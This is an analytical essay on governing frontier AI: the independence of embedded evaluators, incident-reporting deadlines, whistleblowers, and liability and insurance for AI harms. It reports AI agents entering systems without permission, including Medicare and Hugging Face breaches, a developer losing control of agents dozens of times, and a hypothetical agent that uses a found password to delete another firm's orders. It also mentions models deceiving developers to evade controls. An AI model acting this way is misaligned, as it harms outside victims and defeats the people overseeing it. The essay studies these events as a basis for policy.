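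Developers currently choose their own reviewers. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who work on its premises. It can screen them on grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable, but no outside body checks how it uses this power.

Some evaluators are paid by the companies they assess, and others are not. METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce is accepting only computing costs and workspace from OpenAI. Anthropic does pay Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The company aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

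Under pooled funding, each large developer would pay a fee into a common fund, and an independent body would use the money to assign reviewers. A reviewer could then criticise a developer without losing that developer's fees or the chance of another contract. A government would probably have to make the fee compulsory, because otherwise the companies with the most to hide could decline to pay.

An evaluator can depend on a company through social ties as well as money. In the newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

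The second objection is more serious. METR's published criticisms are fairly good evidence that social ties haven't silenced it, but they don't give it any power. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the bank examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. But those examiners work for an agency that can penalise the bank, and the bank can't remove them. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the legal website Just Security, Aswad (2026) also asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The approach creates useful scrutiny, but the company still decides what to do about a bad result.

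No public body accredits reviewers of frontier models. Anthropic says its reviewers should be expert and independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. OpenAI's rules cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. These are sensible first steps, but a buyer can't yet look up whether a reviewer is competent, as it could with an accountant. Accrediting reviewers too early could also do harm if it favoured large audit firms that know how to inspect procedures over small teams that know how models misbehave. Illinois needs to find reviewers with both skills by 2028.

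### How quickly must a company report an incident?

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, specifies that a first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

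A short deadline helps officials warn other possible victims while an attack is still under way. The first report will often be incomplete or wrong, so the EU's approach of an early notice followed by updates seems better than a single report after 15 days.

In September, OpenAI told the Australian government that its agent had breached the Medicare portal in June. Suppose, for illustration, that the company discovered the breach on 30 June. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 3 July, the EU code's five-day rule by 5 July, and California's 15-day rule by 15 July. A report on 1 September, the earliest possible date that month, would have come 63 days after discovery. These deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident, so OpenAI's delay was shorter if it noticed the breach later.

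But the American laws would probably not have required a report. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or the harm that results from a catastrophic risk. The definition also covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York uses a similar definition. A breach of a health portal that injures nobody is unlikely to qualify under either. The EU's definition includes violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, so an equivalent breach of a European portal that exposed patients' data would be more likely to qualify.

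Even a report that met every deadline might not have reached Australia. Developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's new AI office or the European Commission's AI Office, but the rules in those jurisdictions don't require them to tell a foreign government that their agent has entered its system. Australia's planned reporting duty would close that gap for Australians.

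The public learned of the Hugging Face incident sooner, when NPR reported on it on 1 August. Staff from OpenAI, Hugging Face, Anthropic and METR briefed the House Science Committee on 15 September about incidents in which developers lost control of AI. METR's president submitted written testimony to the Senate on 30 September. Congress heard from the developer, the victim and an outside evaluator within about two months of that first report.

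SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report this incident either, since an attack on another company's systems doesn't count unless it causes injury or comes close to a catastrophe. The EU code's five-day deadline fits this incident better, though it is less clear that the Act's reporting duty covers a model still in development. New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference if the incident fell outside the definition. Legislators could fix this by adding any serious unauthorised access to an outside system to the list of reportable incidents and requiring the developer to notify the victim as well as the state. Victims need the facts quickly to repair their systems, and later to decide whether to sue.

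A reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer doesn't know about the incident. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which that search had missed. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, sent the 2 per cent that looked suspicious to a Claude model for closer review, and found no other case as serious. The company told everyone affected.

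Anthropic might never have found that incident if it had not been preparing for an outside review. Developers that monitor their agents less carefully will find fewer incidents to report, so a reporting law should also require developers to monitor their agents and keep the records.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know about a danger that the company has not reported and no assessor has seen. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that it has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Employees who face retaliation can sue. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give employees who use it monthly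 updates on the investigation.

The whistleblower protection has the same gap as the reporting duty. If a safety researcher had objected to OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach, SB 53 would not have protected them, because the delay probably didn't violate the law and the breach was not a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also doesn't cover an engineer outside the safety team who reads a worrying document, though California's general whistleblower law might.

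The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, covering contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Former staff can be especially useful witnesses, as British MPs found when they questioned people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns.

Staff could also raise concerns with embedded assessors, but OpenAI's terms make this difficult. NPR reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people. California's SB 53 doesn't list outside assessors among the people to whom staff can safely disclose a danger, so an employee there would have more legal protection when writing to the attorney general than when talking to an embedded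 assessor.

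## Who is liable when an AI system causes harm?

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the three state frontier laws, so a victim seeking compensation usually has to rely on older liability law. Judges and legislators developed that law for things like careless drivers and faulty machines, and companies are unsure how it applies to AI. Duball reports that Anthropic told investors in its 2026 share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

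### One accident and three possible defendants

Suppose a developer trains a model, and a software company (the deployer) uses it to build an agent that manages stock records. A retailer (the user) tells the agent to clear out its old orders. The agent finds a password in an email, logs into the system of a wholesaler the retailer no longer deals with, and deletes the wholesaler's current orders. The wholesaler loses $2 million and has no contract with any of the three companies.

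To win a negligence case, the wholesaler must prove that a defendant owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. Each defendant may have been careless in a different way. The retailer may have given the agent access to all its email. The deployer may have failed to confine the agent to the retailer's own systems. The developer may have seen the model use stray passwords in tests and released it without a fix or a warning.

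The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for carelessness in 1947. A company is careless if it skips a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. Suppose the deployer could have confined the agent for $100,000, and there was a 10 per cent chance of a $2 million loss if it didn't. The expected harm was $200,000, so the deployer was careless. If the chance had been only 2 per cent, the expected harm would have been $40,000 and the wholesaler would have had to bear the loss itself. Judges and juries seldom have such exact figures, but they often weigh the same things.

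Under product liability, the wholesaler must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. In practice, American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which reintroduces much of the dispute over whether enough care was taken. The deployer is the obvious defendant because it sold the agent. The developer supplied the main component, and the retailer only used the product.

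Software companies have long argued that software isn't a product. After her son's suicide, a mother sued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her pursue product liability claims that concerned the app's design. Character.AI later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. According to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), courts have also refused to give chatbots the protection of Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

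Strict liability makes a defendant liable for harm without proof of carelessness. American courts apply its purest form to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. They ask whether the activity is uncommon and whether it creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Using an AI agent to manage stock records would almost certainly not qualify. A developer that tests a model's hacking skills with the safeguards off is a better candidate for strict liability, though it could argue that better containment would have made the testing safe.

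| Doctrine | What the wholesaler must prove | Most likely defendant | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, carelessness, causation and loss | Any of the three | Showing what a reasonable AI company would have done |
| Product liability | A defect, causation and loss | The deployer or the developer | Showing that a safer design was possible |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity, causation and loss | The developer | Persuading a court that the activity is abnormally dangerous |

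Under all three doctrines, the wholesaler also faces the problem that many American courts don't compensate strangers for purely financial losses. Judges disagree about whether deleted data count as damaged property, so the wholesaler could prove that the deployer was careless and still recover nothing.

### Why causation is hard to prove

The wholesaler has to show that its loss would probably not have happened without the defendant's mistake. This is hard to show because an AI agent can behave differently each time it does the same task. Suppose experts rerun the retailer's instruction 100 times and the agent enters the wholesaler's system 12 times. In another 100 runs, with a filter that the deployer could have installed, it enters 5 times. The filter would have prevented 7 of the 12 accidents, or 58 per cent, so its absence was more likely than not the cause and the wholesaler should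 win. If the agent entered 8 times with the filter, the figure would fall to 33 per cent and the wholesaler would probably lose, even though the missing filter had raised the risk by half.

Such an experiment requires the original model, which the developer may have replaced long before a trial. The defendants also hold most of the records, and even a state with the power to demand them may struggle to get them. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Private claimants can save money by sharing evidence. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, announced three more negligence suits against OpenAI in October, one of them over the death of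 a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the group had already filed a dozen and that California's courts have combined many of them into one proceeding.

Causation is even harder to prove when someone deliberately commits a crime after using a model. A woman suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI could have prevented a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge by telling the police how the shooter used ChatGPT.

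OpenAI's argument weakens as a company learns more about a user's intentions. This could discourage companies from monitoring dangerous conversations, unless courts also hold them responsible for dangers they should have noticed.

### Hacking law and autonomous agents

A claimant can also sue under hacking statutes, which don't require proof of carelessness or a defect. Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the wholesaler would have to show that a defendant intentionally accessed its computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

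On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, made such claims harder to bring against companies that supply agents. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon's website for users. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win because the agent was "a tool, not a person" and the user was the one who had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the user's computer but didn't communicate directly with Amazon's.

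This reasoning could leave the wholesaler with nobody to sue under the hacking statute. If the retailer is treated as having accessed the wholesaler's system, the claim fails because the retailer never meant to access it. Techdirt points to the same gap when agents escape from tests, since no human decided to break in.

The ruling concerned a temporary injunction, so Amazon's case continues, and the judges expressly left open other claims, including negligence. Cooley notes that the result could change if the company had more control over its agent or if its servers communicated directly with the victim's. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the narrow decision. In comments added to the article, law professor Eric Goldman warns that companies can't yet tell when supplying a tool makes them responsible for its use.

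### The Hugging Face lawsuits

OpenAI can't blame a customer for the attack on Hugging Face, because it was running the agents itself. In September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST relies on California's hacking law, which also covers anyone who knowingly causes access to a computer without permission. LASST is suing on its own behalf, although Duball describes the case as a class action. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants a court order against further break-ins and does not seek damages.

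LASST's case depends partly on AB 316, a state law that took effect in January 2026. The law bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It doesn't create a new right to sue, and a defendant can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

LASST must therefore still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, shortly before the attack. If true, this is good evidence that OpenAI was careless, but weaker evidence that it knew its agents would enter Hugging Face's systems.

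LASST also has to show that it suffered its own loss, since Hugging Face is not a party to the case. It argues that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief officials and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that Hugging Face had "structural reasons" for not suing. He may be right, since a company whose business depends on AI developers has more to lose by suing one than an outsider. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

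Bonta's lawsuit has a better chance, because a state attorney general doesn't need to have lost money. He accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its testing and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public. Californian cities and counties used public nuisance law against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. But Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected the theory in a case against an opioid maker in 2021, so it is quite uncertain whether it can be used against AI companies.

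*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI stop the harm, give up profits and pay $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If the court counted each loss of control as a violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI $200,000. If it counted every Californian who saw a misleading statement, and there were a million of them (an invented figure), the penalty could reach $2.5 billion.

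Neither case had produced a ruling on OpenAI's liability by early December.

### How pledges and standards enter court

A victim can't normally enforce a voluntary commitment as a contract, because the company made it to a government or the public and the victim gave nothing in return. But the commitment can help establish the standard of care, the level of caution that a court expects of a reasonable company. If most developers follow a published guide on confining agents, a developer that ignored it will have to explain why. The wholesaler could also cite the voluntary practices that Britain's AI Security Institute recommended in October.

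Common practice may show that a precaution is difficult, but following it isn't a complete defence because it doesn't show that a company was careful enough. In a 1932 case about two barges lost in a storm, Judge Learned Hand's court held the tugboats' owners responsible because the tugs lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. This weakens OpenAI's complaint that California Attorney General Rob Bonta has singled it out over something every major lab faces.

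Breaking a binding rule usually counts for more. California courts presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm they suffered. This would help the wholesaler little if the developer had broken SB 53, because that law mainly addresses catastrophes rather than losses like deleted orders.

A company's own safety policy can also be evidence against it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. Proving this would show that OpenAI had recognised a danger and identified a precaution. A court could still decide that the policy was stricter than the law requires, so breaking it wouldn't automatically be negligent.

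Companies also risk liability for their public promises, because consumer protection law forbids them to mislead people. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over safety claims they consider unfounded. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' evidence includes OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research.

A statement about the present is easier to challenge than a promise about the future. If a company says it monitors every test but doesn't, the statement is false. When a company promises to spend more on safety and later changes its mind, the states will have a stronger case if they can show that it never meant to keep the promise, or continued to advertise it after abandoning it. Deception law also helps customers more than bystanders. The wholesaler never relied on anything the developer announced, so it would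 struggle to claim compensation for a misleading statement.

These lawsuits, like fines for breaking a safety framework, give companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer promises. A company that promises nothing can still face a negligence claim, since a court can compare its conduct with that of its competitors. But if every developer makes vaguer promises, the court will have less to compare it with.

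Legislators can reduce the problem by specifying what companies must disclose, so that a vague disclosure is a breach. They could also copy the rule in American evidence law that if a company repairs a danger after an accident, the victim generally can't use the repair to prove that the company had been careless. A similar rule would make it safer for companies to make promises that go well beyond normal practice, but a company should still be liable if it lies about keeping them.

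### Europe's new rules on defective software

The EU has done the most to make cases easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

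Breaching a binding safety requirement creates a presumption of a defect if the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, but breaching a voluntary standard doesn't. The EU's decision to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 may therefore weaken victims' cases as well as delay official enforcement.

The wholesaler could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. If the agent had deleted someone's family photographs, that person could sue both the deployer and the developer. Free, open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity.

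The directive also does little for a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool, since discrimination alone isn't a kind of damage it covers. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The applicant must therefore rely on national law, which varies by member state.

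### Britain, Japan and India

Britain, Japan and India have no general liability law for AI, so the wholesaler would mostly depend on negligence in all three countries.

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective goods, but lawyers have long doubted whether it covers software supplied without a physical product. Like the EU's directive, it wouldn't compensate a business for lost orders. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists inadequate liability and redress among the ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, and suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Parliament would have to decide whether victims could sue for a breach, because not every statutory duty gives them that right. Since 2013, British workers seeking compensation have generally had to prove negligence, not just that their employer broke a health and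 safety regulation.

Japan's product liability law covers manufactured physical goods. Someone injured by a faulty robot can use it even if the fault was in the robot's software. The wholesaler could not, because the agent was software alone, and would have to prove intent or negligence under the Civil Code. Japanese ministries' AI guidelines carry no penalties, but they could still affect who pays, because a judge could use them to decide what a careful company would have done.

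The wholesaler may have a more direct claim in India. The country's Information Technology Act provides compensation when someone accesses a computer or deletes data without the owner's permission. The wholesaler would still have to show which company was responsible for the agent's actions. India's 2025 AI guidelines propose liability that varies with a company's role, the level of risk and the care it took.

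India also has an unusually strict doctrine for dangerous industries. In a 1987 case about a gas leak in Delhi, decided after the Bhopal disaster, the Supreme Court held that a company engaged in hazardous activity must pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The court added that larger companies should pay more. This doctrine could in principle apply to a developer whose model contributed to a catastrophe, but a judge would first have to accept that developing the model was hazardous in the same sense as storing toxic gas.

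### Can liability replace safety rules?

If companies always paid for the harm they caused, they would have a good reason to prevent it, and governments would need fewer rules. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Liability is better when companies know more than regulators about their own risks, and it is cheaper to run because courts act only after an accident. Regulation is better when companies can't pay for all the harm they might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue. Shavell concluded that society should generally use both.

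Frontier developers know more than regulators, which favours liability. But the other considerations matter more for extreme risks. Victims of an epidemic may never learn that a model helped to start it, and a developer with limited assets may save money by skipping a worthwhile precaution.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets plans to release a model that has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in harm (all invented figures). A $50 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is

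0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million,

so the precaution is worth taking, and Hand's test would count the developer as careless for skipping it. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only

0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million.

The developer saves $30 million by skipping the precaution. Strict liability wouldn't change this, because the developer's assets, not the difficulty of proving the case, limit what it would pay. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $50 billion in assets.

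Some leading AI companies are worth more than that, but their value could collapse after a disaster, just when victims needed compensation. Character.AI, for example, was valued at $1 billion in 2023 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and named possible litigation costs as one cause of its difficulties. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Together these sums are about 5 per cent of the 2023 valuation. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with security over a company's assets are paid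 before people who are suing it.

Lawsuits can also substitute for regulation. In September Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, a condition that a legislature would normally impose. A court order could prevent harm that damages would come too late to repair, and it depends less on the company's ability to pay. But a judge who hears one case has less evidence about the whole industry than a regulator does, and an order against OpenAI wouldn't bind its competitors.

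### Insurance, punitive damages and protection from suit

Governments could require developers to insure against harm they couldn't pay for themselves. In the example, an insurer that covered the full $100 billion would need to charge at least $100 million if the developer skipped the precaution. If taking the precaution cut the premium to almost nothing, the developer would spend the $50 million on it.

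Liability insurance encourages precautions only if the insurer can check them. Otherwise it will charge careful and careless developers the same, and being careful won't lower a developer's premium. Insurers also base prices on past losses, and there are no past AI catastrophes to study. They may not want to cover AI at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

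Compulsory insurance is more practical for ordinary accidents. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates people injured while the car is driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the software or the sensor failed. A similar scheme would suit the wholesaler, since the insurers could argue afterwards over how much the retailer, the deployer and the developer each owe. For larger risks, American nuclear plants each buy about $500 million of cover and agree to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. AI developers could pool their risks too, but a fund of that size would cover less than a fifth of the cost of the disaster in the example.

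In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil instead proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe. The developer would then pay in advance for a disaster that would bankrupt it.

Suppose the model in the example also has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 million accident, and the same precaution would prevent it. The developer's assets would fall $80 billion short of covering the possible catastrophe, which is an expected shortfall of $80 million. To make up for this, a court would have to add $8 billion to the damages for each small accident, because 1 per cent of $8 billion is $80 million. The developer can afford $8 billion, and its total expected cost rises to about $100 million.

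| Rule in the example | Expected cost to the developer of skipping the precaution | Does it spend $50m? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability, unlimited assets | $100m | Yes |
| Ordinary liability, $20bn in assets | $20m | No |
| Full insurance, with a premium that reflects precautions | At least $100m | Yes |
| Full insurance, with the same premium for everyone | Nothing extra | No |
| Weil's punitive damages | About $100m | Yes |
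| Immunity for meeting a standard that omits the precaution | Nothing | No |

Weil's proposal deals well with the problem of limited assets, but courts would find it very hard to apply. No jury could reliably tell a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe from a 0.01 per cent chance, yet the award would differ tenfold. Punitive damages in the United States normally require proof of something worse than carelessness. The Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the victim's loss, whereas $8 billion is 800 times. British courts award such damages only in narrow circumstances, and Japanese courts don't award them. Legislators would probably have to create the remedy, and it would still fail if the first serious accident were the catastrophe itself.

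Companies often prefer a safe harbour, which protects them from being sued if they meet a recognised standard. Ohio has offered a limited version for data breaches since 2018, giving a defence to businesses that follow recognised cybersecurity frameworks. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting AI developers from some lawsuits over mistakes by professionals, such as doctors, who use their products. Developers would have to publish technical information about their models in return.

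A safe harbour makes voluntary standards more attractive and could offset the incentive to promise less, but it can also remove the reason to do anything beyond the standard. If a $10 million testing programme is enough for full immunity, a developer will run the tests and skip the $50 million precaution. Victims would also bear the losses from any mistake in the standard, which is a serious objection while standards for frontier models are unfinished and companies help to write them.

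A weaker form of protection would be safer. If an independent auditor had confirmed that a developer met the standard, a court could presume that the developer was careful, but the victim could rebut this with evidence that the developer knew of a danger the standard missed. Legislators could also exclude catastrophic harm from the protection, because existing standards are least tested for such harm and a company's assets are least likely to cover it.
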